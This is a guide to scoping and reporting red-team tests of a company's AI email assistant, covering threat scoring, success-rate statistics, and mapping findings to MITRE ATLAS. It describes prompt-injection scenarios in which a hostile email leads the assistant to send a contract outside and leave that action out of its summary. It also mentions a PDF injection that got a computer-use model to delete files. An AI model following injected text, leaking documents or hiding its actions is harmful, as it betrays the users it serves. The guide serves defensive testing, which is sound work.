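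Testers learn more from a failed attempt if they record the furthest step it reached. If the mail filter blocks every test message, they have not yet tested the model. They can then place the same text directly in the model's input and continue from there. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) suggests this kind of "assumed-breach" test for systems that are deeply integrated into a business. A success would support only the narrower claim that the assistant leaks documents once a message gets past the filter, but the engineers would still want to know this because the filter may miss a message in the future.

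### Choosing what to test

The company gives each threat a score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for impact, and multiplies them. The numbers below are invented to show the method:

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Tester-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1. Email makes the assistant send out documents | 4 | 5 | 20 | 7.2 |
| T4. User reads documents beyond their permission | 3 | 5 | 15 | 5.4 |
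| T2. Planted document changes answers | 3 | 4 | 12 | 4.3 |
| T3. False memory persists | 3 | 4 | 12 | 4.3 |
| T6. Altered software dependency | 2 | 5 | 10 | 3.6 |
| T7. Log store leaks conversations | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| T5. Assistant discloses its system prompt | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| T8. Theft of the vendor's model weights | – | – | Excluded | 0 |

T1 scores 4 for likelihood because anyone can send an email. T5 scores 5 for likelihood because curious employees will certainly try it, but 1 for impact because this company's system prompt contains only instructions about tone and format. T8 gets no score because the company cannot authorise an attack on the vendor.

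The team should involve people other than the testers in the scoring, because a tester may know that an injection is easy without knowing that the company is halfway through a confidential merger. The Japan AI Safety Institute has the attack planner explain which attacks are possible, data scientists and security staff judge how feasible they are and how they would affect the systems, and managers and risk specialists estimate the cost to the business.

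The company keeps five of the 30 tester-days for open-ended probing, in case the list is missing something. It divides the other 25 among the threats that score at least 10, in proportion to their scores. Those scores add up to 69, so T1 gets 25 × 20/69, or about 7.2 days. The days in the table add up to slightly less than 25 because of rounding.

The team should then adjust this division by hand, because a serious threat may be quick to test. For example, the team might be able to settle T4 in an afternoon with two test accounts. If the engineers already know that the code has no permission check, they should add one before testing starts, so that the testers can spend their time trying to get around it. Testing T1 and T3 also involves some of the same work, since both threats begin with an instruction hidden in an email. To avoid repeating such work, the Japan AI Safety Institute recommends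 trying common prompt attacks once, then adapting the successful ones to particular scenarios.

T5 and T7 stay in the scope document, recorded as untested. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends that teams report high-risk scenarios even when they decide not to carry them out. Without such a record, a manager reading the report a year later could take the absence of findings about the log store as a sign that it was secure. A simple automated check could cover part of each threat. For T5, a script could ask for the system prompt in several ways after every update and search the replies for a marked phrase. For T7, another script could list the accounts that can open the log store and alert someone when the list changes.

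In *AI pentest scoping playbook*, the security practitioner Devansh tells companies to be exhaustive about components and to write test cases for all ten risks on OWASP's list for language-model applications, because testers will not look for what is out of scope. This is a good way to check the list of threats for gaps. It works less well for dividing a fixed amount of testing time, because an even split of 30 days among the ten risks would give disclosure of the system prompt as much time as prompt injection.

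### What is wrong with multiplying the scores

The scores are ordinal, so they rank threats but don't measure how far apart they are. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying the scores treats it as if it were. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems with this kind of assessment and argues for replacing it with fully quantitative methods.

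One of these problems is range compression, in which a single score covers very different amounts. Losses of $5 million and $500 million might both get a 5. Another is risk inversion, in which the smaller risk gets the higher score. Suppose T2 has a 20% chance of happening in a year and would cost $500,000, while T6 has a 5% chance and would cost $10 million. The expected annual loss is $100,000 from T2 and $500,000 from T6. But T2 scores 12 and T6 scores 10, so the company would spend more time on the smaller risk.

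The cut-off at 10 also means that a one-point change in likelihood can decide whether a threat is tested at all, and few people can estimate likelihood precisely enough to defend a 3 over a 2. If one person at the meeting persuades the others that the likelihood of T7 is 3 instead of 2, its score rises from 8 to 12. It then goes from no testing to 3.7 days, all taken from the other items.

The company could estimate probabilities and losses directly, as in the comparison of T2 and T6. Unlike a score of "2", "a 5% chance each year" is specific enough for people to dispute and to correct when evidence arrives. The estimates may still be poor. The company has never knowingly suffered a T1 attack, so its probability for T1 would be a guess. It should write down a range, perhaps 2% to 40%, and check whether the choice of tests changes within it. If T1 stays at the top across the whole range, the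 team does not need a better estimate.

The team could also set the scope without arithmetic, by requiring a test for every threat with an impact of 5 that it has the authority to test and ranking the rest by discussion. This would keep T1, T4 and T6 in scope whatever their likelihood. For a list of eight threats, ranking by discussion is probably good enough, and the multiplied scores are most useful for exposing disagreements. The company should keep the reasons beside the numbers, because it will need to check those reasons when the system changes.

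### When to close an item

The same email can work on one attempt and not on another, because a language model's output usually involves some randomness. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that failures may not repeat. OWASP recommends trying each prompt several times and gives an example of one that works after 15 attempts.

A single success, such as the dummy contract arriving outside, is enough to confirm a scope item. More attempts only show how often the attack works. That rate helps engineers judge a repair, but it is a poor basis for comparing T1 with T4 because their tests are quite different. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such success rates can count as measurements of a system's safety. Its framework is less suited to exercises that mainly look for examples of bad behaviour, such as a confirmed scope item.

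Closing an item without a success is harder. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n attempts fail is then (1 − p)^n. The team looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. If the true rate were any higher, a run of n failures would happen less than one time in twenty. The bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand described it in 1983. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AI testing.

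| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 45% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 78% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% |

The right number of attempts depends on what the attacker can do. After 60 failures the success rate could still be almost 5%, and a stranger can send more than one email. At a rate of 5%, someone who sends 20 independent messages has a 64% chance that at least one will work. The company therefore asks for 300 failed attempts before it closes T1. A script can send the messages and check the outside mailbox, so 300 attempts take much less than 300 times the effort of one.

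The rule is unnecessary for T6. No language model is involved, and a build system with fixed settings should consistently accept or consistently reject the same altered package. The testers should try each route a package could enter by, but they would learn nothing more from repeating one 300 times.

Testing the steps of a path separately can save attempts. Suppose one malicious message in ten gets past the mail filter, and the model follows one in ten of those that do. The whole attack works once in a hundred times, so the testers need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. If they test each step separately, they need only 29 attempts on the filter and 29 on the model to have the same chance of seeing each one fail. This saving depends on the steps being independent, which they may not be. A message mild enough to pass the filter might also be too mild to work on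 the model, so the testers should try some attacks from end to end.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but test emails rarely are. Testers usually write a few and then vary the wording, so if one version fails, similar ones will probably fail too. Kaur suggests a standard correction, which divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of attempts in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 60 attempts in six groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 60 attempts are then equivalent to about 32 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 4.9% to about 9%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but positive correlation within groups certainly raises the bound.

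Sending the same email again is also different from writing a new one. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. From this a reader can estimate, with 95% confidence, that between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts produce such a response. The reader can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, because the card doesn't give how many harmful responses there were. The example company should record how many different emails its testers wrote, how often they sent each one, and how many attempts succeeded.

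Missed successes also raise the upper bound on the success rate. If the scorer catches only 90% of successes, 60 attempts with none flagged would leave a possible success rate of up to 5.4% instead of 4.9%.

Even if the testers count every failure correctly, the bound covers only the kinds of attack they tried. Kaur shows that a clean result on one set of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate for another set, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. If all 300 emails were in English and in plain text, the test does not show how often an instruction in Polish or inside an attached image would succeed. A real attacker also would not choose at random from the testers' list, but would drop what fails and build on what partly works.

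Testers can adapt too, but then they cannot count every message as a separate attempt. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the response to the last, has carried out one trial. A second trial needs a different tester or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first. If five such campaigns all failed, the formula above would give an upper bound of 45%.

Kaur shows that adaptive testing can still provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts, despite that figure. Suppose a skilled tester would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the tester fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If each prompt on a fixed list would succeed once in 1,000 tries against an unsafe system and half as often against an acceptable one, about 4,400 prompts would all have to fail to provide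 the same evidence. However, if the tester would break an acceptable system 85% of the time, one failure would reduce the odds by only a third.

The company therefore needs some idea of how good its testers are. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model known to have the weakness. For T1, the company could ask the testers to also attack a copy of the assistant with its defences switched off. If they cannot get the contract out of the weakened copy, their failure against the real assistant is little evidence that the assistant is secure. Estimating how often they would break an acceptable system is harder, because the company first has to define "acceptable".

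A careful closing entry for T1 might read: "Not confirmed in 300 attempts with 75 different emails, all in English, or in two separate campaigns by testers who adapted their messages." It should also give the date and the version of each component. An entry of "Secure against prompt injection" would go far beyond what the testers found.

### What else the scope document settles

The threat records cover what to attack and how to judge the result, and the rest of the document covers the test conditions. Devansh's outline has nine sections and includes a system diagram, the owner and version of every component, the testers' tools, and what counts as passing. Devansh expects 10 to 20 pages and warns that a shorter document is missing something. An assistant with seven components may need fewer pages, as long as the testers can tell from the document whether they may try a given attack.

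The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends deciding component by component how much to tell the testers. The testers can't inspect the vendor's model, but the company wrote the orchestration code and can show them the source. For T1, the company gives one tester only an employee's email address, to imitate the stranger, while a colleague with access to the logs checks how far each message gets.

**Where to test.** A test copy of the assistant, with invented documents and mailboxes, protects real employees from mistakes. But its filters, permissions or stored memories may differ from those of the live system, and the Japan AI Safety Institute warns that the results may differ too. The live system gives more realistic results at greater risk. A test of T3, for instance, could leave a false memory that affects an employee weeks later. The company runs all its attacks on the test copy, then repeats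 a few harmless ones on the live system using accounts created for testing.

The company also has to decide whether to leave its alarms on during the exercise. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests asking for temporary changes to monitoring where necessary, since the exercise may produce a flood of alerts. But it also wants the final report to say whether the system's operators noticed successful attacks, and they are unlikely to notice them with the alarms off. The company could turn the alarms off while a script sends its 300 emails and turn them back on for the adaptive campaigns.

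**Permission from third parties.** Tests that use the vendor's model must follow the vendor's terms, which may limit the number of requests. The Japan AI Safety Institute also tells testers to avoid floods of requests and even single requests designed to use up a service's resources. The company should check the terms before it plans 300 attempts, and ask the vendor in advance for any logs it needs. If it hires outside testers, the contract should cover how they must handle confidential information and whether they may subcontract.

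The scope also sets how far the testers take each attack. For some items, evidence that an attack is possible may be enough. The Japan AI Safety Institute distinguishes between pointing out a possible attack, providing evidence that it would probably work, and carrying it out. For T6, the testers could check whether the assistant uses a package version with a known flaw, or install their altered package in the test copy. The company chooses to have them install the package, because a list of versions would not show whether the build system detects tampering. For T1, the company wants the testers to send out the dummy contract but forbids them to send out a real one.

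Testers need to know in advance what would end or interrupt the exercise. The company chooses four events: a real document leaves the company, a test message reaches someone outside the exercise, the live assistant slows down noticeably, or someone suspects a real attack is under way. An employee who has heard about the exercise might mistake a real intruder for a tester, so the document names a person who can quickly say which activity belongs to the exercise. Testers also tell that person about any critical finding without waiting for the report.

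As OWASP recommends, the company states what the testers must not do. It rules out T8, other attacks on the vendor's servers, denial of service and attempts to deceive real employees, and gives a reason for each. NVIDIA defines the systems in scope partly to keep its AI red team from straying outside machine learning. The example company should be careful with such a rule, because it could exclude the log store.

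After the exercise, the testers delete their planted documents and false memories, the company closes their temporary accounts, and its engineers restore any defences they relaxed. The scope document should assign these jobs to named people, since a forgotten test document with a false bank account number is just as dangerous as one planted by a criminal.

### How software can narrow the scope

A team can write a good scope document and then choose software that can't test much of what it covers. CSET surveyed 23 resources for AI red-teaming and related evaluation, 18 of which could run tests directly against a system. The other five supported testers in ways such as writing prompts. CSET concluded that each tool has a built-in threat model, because its design determines which systems it can reach, which attackers it can imitate and what results it can report.

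CSET found two main types of tool. Benchmark-style tools run a ready-made set of prompts. They are convenient and can run many tests at once, but a fixed set of prompts may miss failures that emerge over a long conversation or when the attacker adapts. CSET's example is NVIDIA's Garak, which centres on prompt injection. Evaluation harnesses, such as Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, let teams build their own tests. The team must supply the data and write code, so testers who cannot program may be left with the threat model the tool's developers chose.

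Suppose the example company buys a tool that types prompts into the chat interface and scores the replies. The tool could test T5 well, but the company had decided that T5 was not worth a tester's time. It could not send an email from outside, so it would miss the route in T1. It might also start a new conversation for every prompt, in which case it could not find T3. It would then report an attack success rate for "the assistant", which would not show that most of the scope had gone untested.

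Scoring can also change the scope. More than half of the tools in CSET's survey used an AI system to judge replies, and none had explicit infrastructure for people to do so. CSET found no discussion in the tools' documentation of how reliable these scores were. An AI judge is better at interpreting meaning than a phrase search, so it might well recognise a refusal that quotes the phrase. But a judge that sees only the reply cannot determine whether the contract has reached the outside mailbox.

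CSET's list of questions for choosing a tool includes whether the tool gives access in a way that imitates the relevant attacker and whether it saves enough data to repeat a test. For each scope item, the company can ask whether the tool can start where the attacker starts and whether it can detect the agreed sign of success. For T1, a short script that sends emails and checks a mailbox would do both, but the chat tool would do neither. For T3, the company could use a harness that keeps the memory between conversations, or have a tester do the work by hand.

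## How are findings mapped to MITRE ATLAS and similar catalogues?

Suppose the testers' email works and the dummy contract arrives in the outside mailbox. The company has confirmed T1, but the label "T1" means nothing to the vendor, an auditor or another company whose assistant has the same flaw. To let these people compare the finding with others, the testers map it, which means adding identifiers from public catalogues of attacks and weaknesses. The main catalogue for attacks on AI systems is MITRE ATLAS.

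### How ATLAS is organised

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. In both, a tactic is what the attacker wants at a given step, such as getting in or taking data out. A technique is a way of getting it, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. In MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the July release of the catalogue's data, "LLM Prompt Injection" has the identifier AML.T0051 and three sub-techniques:

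- **AML.T0051.000, Direct:** the attacker enters the text as a user of the model.
- **AML.T0051.001, Indirect:** the model takes in the text from another source, such as a website or database.
- **AML.T0051.002, Triggered:** a user's action or an event in the victim's systems sets off the injection.

The July release of ATLAS has 16 tactics. Fourteen have counterparts in ATT&CK, including Initial Access, Persistence and Exfiltration (getting stolen data out). The other two are AI Model Access, which covers how an attacker reaches a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers how the attacker prepares, for instance by training a substitute model to practise on.

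ATLAS and ATT&CK number their tactics differently, so testers need to keep the "AML." prefix on ATLAS IDs. AML.TA0005 is Execution in ATLAS, while TA0005 is Stealth in ATT&CK.

Each technique also lists the kinds of system it applies to: predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI, or "enterprise", meaning ordinary business systems. A team can filter the catalogue by this field, but it may miss relevant techniques. In June 2026 MITRE added an entry on stolen browser cookies, which can let an attacker enter an AI application as a user who has already logged in. The description includes reading sensitive conversations through a support worker's account, which is very close to T7. But the entry lists only predictive AI, so a company that filtered for generative and agentic AI would miss it.

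ATLAS also contains mitigations. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) defines these as security concepts and types of technology that can prevent a technique from succeeding. One is an AI bill of materials, which lists the models, datasets and other parts of a system. Some mitigations are better at detecting an attack than preventing it. For example, PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the catalogue, lists the logging of AI activity (AML.M0024) as a mitigation for indirect prompt injection. Logging can help a team notice that someone has sent the model an unsafe prompt.

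The case studies describe individual attacks, either real incidents or exercises. In one real incident, unknown attackers exploited Ray, a program for running AI workloads on many machines, without needing to trick a model. Ray's interface for submitting jobs did not check whether the sender had permission. Security scans left this out because people disagreed about whether it was a flaw or a feature. According to Colter and colleagues, attackers used it over seven months to steal sensitive information and mine cryptocurrency, at an estimated cost to users of almost $1 billion.

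An exercise from October 2024 is closer to T1. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid an instruction in a PDF file. The target was a version of Anthropic's Claude that can operate a computer. According to PromptRiskDB, when a user asked Claude to work with the file, it ran a command to delete the user's files. An exercise shows that an attack can work, while an incident also shows that someone had a reason to carry it out.

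### What the maturity labels are good for

In September 2025 MITRE added a label to each technique for the strength of the evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident that targeted an AI system.

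The ATLAS website now has a filter for these labels. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) says the filter helps users prioritise between emerging and mature threats. The example company can look up its threats before it settles the scope. Several entries use the term "RAG" (retrieval-augmented generation), which is what the assistant does with its document index.

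| Threat | Closest entry in ATLAS | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| T1. Email makes the assistant send out documents | AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Realized |
| T2. Planted document changes answers | AML.T0070, RAG Poisoning | Demonstrated |
| T3. False memory persists | AML.T0080.000, Memory | Demonstrated |
| T4. User reads documents beyond their permission | AML.T0085.000, RAG Databases | Demonstrated |
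| T5. Assistant discloses its system prompt | AML.T0056, Extract LLM System Prompt | Feasible |
| T8. Theft of the vendor's model weights | AML.T0048.004, AI Intellectual Property Theft | Realized |

The table leaves out T6 and T7, which are mostly ordinary intrusions.

The labels can inform the likelihood scores. Attackers have used agents' tools to take data out, which supports the company's score of 4 for T1. For T2 and T3, the labels record successful demonstrations but no real attacks, so a 3 looks reasonable. The labels don't measure impact or show whether this assistant is vulnerable. T8 is labelled Realized, but the company has no right to test it.

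A low label is a poor reason to skip a test. Some labels look inconsistent. Extracting a system prompt is labeled only Feasible, although a nearly identical entry for discovering a system prompt, AML.T0069.002, is labeled Demonstrated. The definition of Realized also excludes some real attacks. MITRE labels deepfake phishing Feasible, although the entry's references include a scam that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. The scam does not meet the definition because it deceived people and did not target an AI system.

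A technique and its narrower forms can also have different labels. Prompt injection as a whole is Realized, but its indirect form is only Demonstrated. A company that tested only Realized techniques could therefore leave out indirect injection, the step T1 depends on.

### Mapping the T1 finding

The testers can map a finding in six steps:

1. Write down what happened as a sequence of observed steps, in plain words. It is best to do this before opening the catalogue, because it is easy to start describing an attack in whatever terms the catalogue provides.
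2. Give each step a tactic by asking what the attacker gained from it.
3. Choose the narrowest technique that the evidence supports. If the evidence fits a technique but not any one of its sub-techniques, use the technique.
4. Note the component involved and the evidence for the step.
5. Mark any step that has no match, instead of forcing it into the nearest entry.
6. Record the catalogue's name and version.

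Here is the result for a successful test of T1, using ATLAS release 2026.07:

| Observed step | Tactic | Technique | Component | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A tester's email arrives from outside | Initial Access (AML.TA0004) | AML.T0093, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Email tool | Mail server log |
| 2. The employee asks for a summary of new mail | None | None, because this is ordinary use | Chat interface | Conversation log |
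| 3. The model follows the email's instruction and asks for the contract | Execution (AML.TA0005) | AML.T0051.001, Indirect | Model | Saved model input and output |
| 4. The index returns the dummy contract | Collection (AML.TA0009) | AML.T0085.000, RAG Databases | Document index | Search log |
| 5. The email tool sends the contract outside | Exfiltration (AML.TA0010) | AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Email tool | Tool log, and the contract in the testers' mailbox |
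| 6. The summary does not mention the message that the assistant sent | No match | No match | Model | Conversation log |

In the first row, "Public-facing application" covers not only websites but also email, shared documents and helpdesk tickets, which MITRE explicitly includes.

In step 3, Execution is the best fit because this is the point at which the system starts doing what the attacker wants. The fit is imperfect, since MITRE defines Execution as trying to run malicious code, and a sentence in an email is not code in the usual sense. The testers also choose Indirect over Triggered. Both definitions fit, since the text came from an email and the employee's request activated it, but the testers choose Indirect because the saved input shows where the text came from. Triggered would describe the attack better if the assistant had processed new mail automatically. Another team might reasonably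 choose differently, so the testers write down their reason.

Missing logs can make a label less precise. Without the search log for step 4, the testers could not confirm that the contract's text came from the index rather than another source, such as the long-term memory, so they would use the broader AML.T0085, Data from AI Services.

The label for step 5 depends on how the attack ended. If the company's mail filter had stopped the outgoing message, the testers could still record AML.T0053, AI Agent Tool Invocation, because the attacker had made the assistant use its email tool, but not AML.T0086, because no data would have left the company.

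In step 6, the employee reads a normal summary and has no reason to suspect anything. ATLAS has an entry, AML.T0067, for attackers who manipulate parts of a response to make it look trustworthy, but the testers leave the step unmatched because their email did not tell the model what to put in the summary. If they keep finding the same gap, they can propose a new technique to MITRE.

The testers should also leave out techniques they did not use. AML.T0068 covers prompts the attacker has hidden or disguised, so it applies only if the testers hid or disguised theirs. AML.T0077 covers leaks that occur when the user's screen displays the model's response, for example when the response loads an image from the attacker's server. Adding AML.T0077 merely because data left the company would send the engineers to check the wrong component.

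Testers label only the steps that a failed attempt reached. If the model requested the contract but the index rejected the request, the mapping would stop at step 3. The testers can list the later techniques as planned but not reached, so that nobody mistakes them for successes.

A list of identifiers loses the order of events, so the testers should also record the sequence. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre that works with companies, maintains a format for this called Attack Flow. The Center's *Blog Posts* describe Attack Flow's fourth version as a way to turn evidence from an incident into connected flows.

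The centre also drew an attack flow for incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) maps the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS and looks for "chokepoints", the techniques that attackers rely on. The example company can look for chokepoints in its own findings. If T1 and T3 both succeed, both will have used AML.T0051.001, so a model that resisted indirect injection would help with both. Since only the vendor can change the model, the company could start at step 5 by making the email tool ask the employee before it sends anything outside the company, although this would not stop false memories.

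### Which catalogue serves which reader

An ATLAS mapping describes what the attacker did. An engineer also needs to know what to repair, and a manager needs to know which risk the finding belongs to. Other catalogues are better for these purposes.

**ATT&CK** covers ordinary intrusions, so it suits much of T6 and T7. If an intruder reads the log store with a stolen password, the company can map the finding to ATT&CK's Valid Accounts entry (T1078). ATLAS also includes some of these methods and often links to the ATT&CK version. Phishing, for example, is AML.T0052 in ATLAS and T1566 in ATT&CK.

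The two catalogues now overlap more. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October 2026, adds techniques that target AI, techniques in which attackers use AI, and a campaign in which attackers used AI to help them break into Mexican government systems. A Japanese news report, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), lists prompt injection and the theft of information through AI agents, the central steps of T1, among the additions.

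AI is still a small part of ATT&CK. The whole Enterprise matrix grew from 222 to 227 techniques and from 475 to 479 sub-techniques between versions 19 and 20. Version 19 already mentioned prompt injection in passing. A version comparison by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense includes text about attackers hiding injections in emails with invisible characters.

The new entries are useful because many security operations teams already sort their alerts by ATT&CK technique. Colter and colleagues wrote in 2024 that MITRE would update ATLAS whenever a new version of ATT&CK came out. But the July release of ATLAS came out before ATT&CK version 20, so it has no links to the new entries, and testers have to match them by hand.

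**OWASP's lists** name risks in terms a manager can follow. In the 2025 list for language-model applications, T1 fits LLM01, Prompt Injection, and LLM06, Excessive Agency, which means giving a system more power to act than it needs. These labels are enough for a manager to add the finding to the company's list of risks and assign someone to it, though they don't describe the route through the assistant.

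**Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)**, also run by MITRE, lists types of mistakes in software and hardware. T1 maps to CWE-441, the "confused deputy" problem, and to CWE-1427, the failure to neutralise untrusted text before it goes into a language model's prompt. CWE-441 is probably more helpful here, because engineers can make the email tool require the employee's confirmation before it sends a document, while nobody has a completely reliable way to neutralise untrusted text.

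**NIST's taxonomy** gives the class of attack, here indirect prompt injection with a privacy compromise as its goal. Researchers and auditors can use it to find studies of similar attacks and defences. NIST designed the indexes in its November 2026 draft for precise references, so a report can cite a single entry instead of a whole chapter.

One T1 finding could therefore carry all of these labels:

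| Catalogue | Labels | Reader | What the reader does with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | AML.T0093, AML.T0051.001, AML.T0085.000, AML.T0086 | Red team | Repeats the attack after a repair and looks for similar case studies |
| ATT&CK version 20 | Entries for prompt injection and theft through AI agents | Security operations staff | Set up alerts alongside those for ordinary intrusions |
| OWASP list, 2025 | LLM01, LLM06 | Manager responsible for the assistant | Records the risk and assigns an owner |
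| CWE | CWE-441, CWE-1427 | Engineers | Identify the type of mistake and look for it in other tools |
| NIST taxonomy | Indirect prompt injection, privacy compromise | Auditors and researchers | Compare the finding with published work on the same class of attack |

The company should keep all of a finding's labels in one record. If each team copies the finding into its own system under its own label, a manager may later count the same flaw several times.

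Not every finding needs all five catalogues. In T4, an employee asks an ordinary question and the assistant fails to check permissions. CWE-862, Missing Authorization, identifies almost exactly what the engineers need to fix, while the ATLAS label adds little because nobody used an attack technique. In T1, the ATLAS sequence is much more useful because the engineers could stop the attack at several points.

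### What a new release does to old reports

ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE (2021) launched it with 30 techniques, and version 5.0 had 66 in September 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* reports 84 for version 5.1 in November 2025. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) includes an archived copy of the May 2026 data, which contains 101 techniques.

The latest count is 170 techniques, from *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (August 2026) by EC-Council, which trains and certifies security staff. That total probably includes sub-techniques, since the catalogue is unlikely to have gained 69 top-level techniques in three months.

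| Release or count | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 (version 5.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 (version 5.1) | 16 | 84 | 56 | – |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | – | – |
| August 2026 | 16 | 170, probably including sub-techniques | – | 57 |

On that reading, the total rose from 112 to 170 in less than a year. Much of the growth concerns agents. Cunningham and Dotter report that an industry collaboration, which finished a phase of work in April 2026, helped develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies. MITRE now publishes releases monthly, so a team should check for a newer one before it copies identifiers from an old report.

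New entries can make an old mapping look incomplete. Suppose the company had run the same T1 test in August 2025. The testers could have used AML.T0051.001 for the injection and AML.T0053 for the misuse of the email tool, but MITRE had not yet added the entries they now use for the email's arrival, the search of the index and the theft through the tool. Someone comparing the two reports by their labels might conclude that the newer attack went further, although the steps were identical.

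Names and numbers change too. AML.T0053 was "LLM Plugin Compromise" until September 2025, when MITRE renamed it "AI Agent Tool Invocation". AML.T0058, which used to stand for publishing poisoned models, is missing from the July 2026 list, which refers to poisoned models under AML.T0115.001 instead. Readers who look up a number from a report may therefore find a different name or no entry, so testers should include the name as well.

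Sometimes a whole tactic changes, as when MITRE split Defense Evasion in two in version 19 of ATT&CK, released in April 2026. Stealth, which kept the number TA0005, covers ways of hiding, and Defense Impairment, TA0112, covers ways of disabling the defences. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month points to guidance on making the change. SCYTHE, a security company, warns that every report and detection rule that refers to Defense Evasion now has to refer to one of the two new tactics. Someone has to reread the evidence to decide which, because the old label does not show whether the attacker hid from an alarm or switched it off. The July release of ATLAS still has a single Defense Evasion tactic, which links to TA0005, so a reader who follows that link from a finding about a disabled alarm will reach Stealth instead of Defense Impairment.

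Updates can also break software. MITRE (2021) supplied sample code with the ATLAS data, which reads the tactics and techniques from a list called "matrices". The 2026 files no longer contain that list, so a script based on the sample would fail. That failure would be easy to notice, unlike one where the script keeps running but silently drops identifiers it does not recognise.

The company should leave the labels in old reports unchanged and record which catalogue release they came from. To compare this year's findings with last year's, it can map the old evidence again and store the new labels beside the originals, with the date. It can do this only if the testers kept a plain description of each step, which is another reason to write one before opening the catalogue.

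MITRE makes some of this easier. Its *Version History* page provides permanent links to old versions of the ATT&CK website, and ATT&CK releases come with machine-readable changelogs. MITRE's published ATLAS code includes a copy of ATT&CK Sync, a tool that helps organisations bring new versions into their own systems. The company can update its mappings when it repeats a test or compares reports, rather than every month.

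### Replaying techniques as automated tests

Once testers have mapped a finding, they may want to repeat the attack automatically after each change to the system. MITRE's Caldera program already carries out ATT&CK techniques against a network to test its defences. Cunningham and Dotter describe early work on doing the same for AI systems. The team has produced guidance and a structure for "playbooks", which are scripts that set up and run an attack. The first scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and users can choose which model to attack. As of May 2026, MITRE planned to publish the code and connect it to Caldera through plug-ins.

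A playbook like this could save a team from writing its first tests from scratch, but a technique's identifier does not fully specify a test. AML.T0051.001 covers text from an email, a website or a database, and these reach the example assistant by different routes. A script that attacks a chatbot through its chat window would not test T1, even if its report was labelled prompt injection.

For T1, the company can use its existing script that sends the 300 test emails. The testers can attach the four ATLAS identifiers to it and run it whenever the vendor updates the model or the engineers change the email tool. They should also write some new messages each time, because a repair may block the old wording without fixing the weakness.

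## What does coverage of an attack catalogue prove, and what does it leave out?

Once the company has attached ATLAS identifiers to its tests, it can draw a coverage map, a grid of the catalogue's techniques with the tested ones coloured in. Security teams already draw such maps for ATT&CK, usually to show which techniques would set off their alarms. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) grants that the maps are easy to communicate but asks what "covered" means on them.

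The file behind a map can hold details that the map's colours don't show. MITRE's *Volt Typhoon (G1017)* maps the techniques of a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group. Its entry for finding local accounts has a score, a colour and a comment naming the commands the group ran. A manager looking at the map on a slide sees the colour but not the comment, which contains the evidence.

### What "12 of 15 techniques tested" can mean

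Suppose the company reports that it has tested 12 of the 15 ATLAS techniques relevant to its assistant. A reader might conclude that 80% of the work is done, or even that the assistant is 80% secure. A company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud, Inam and colleagues that its customers took 90% coverage of ATT&CK to mean "90% secure" (*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*).

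The 80% depends on who chose the 15 relevant techniques. If a colleague had counted 20 as relevant, the same tests would give 60%. If the team had decided that the three untested techniques were irrelevant, it could have reported 100% without any more testing.

A coloured cell also does not show how much effort the testers made. They might have sent one email or a thousand. Automation makes it easy to run many attempts. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a tool that has more than 450 ways to transform a prompt, maps its findings to ATLAS automatically and displays them in dashboards. Hundreds of rewordings of one weak idea could colour a cell without testing the technique thoroughly.

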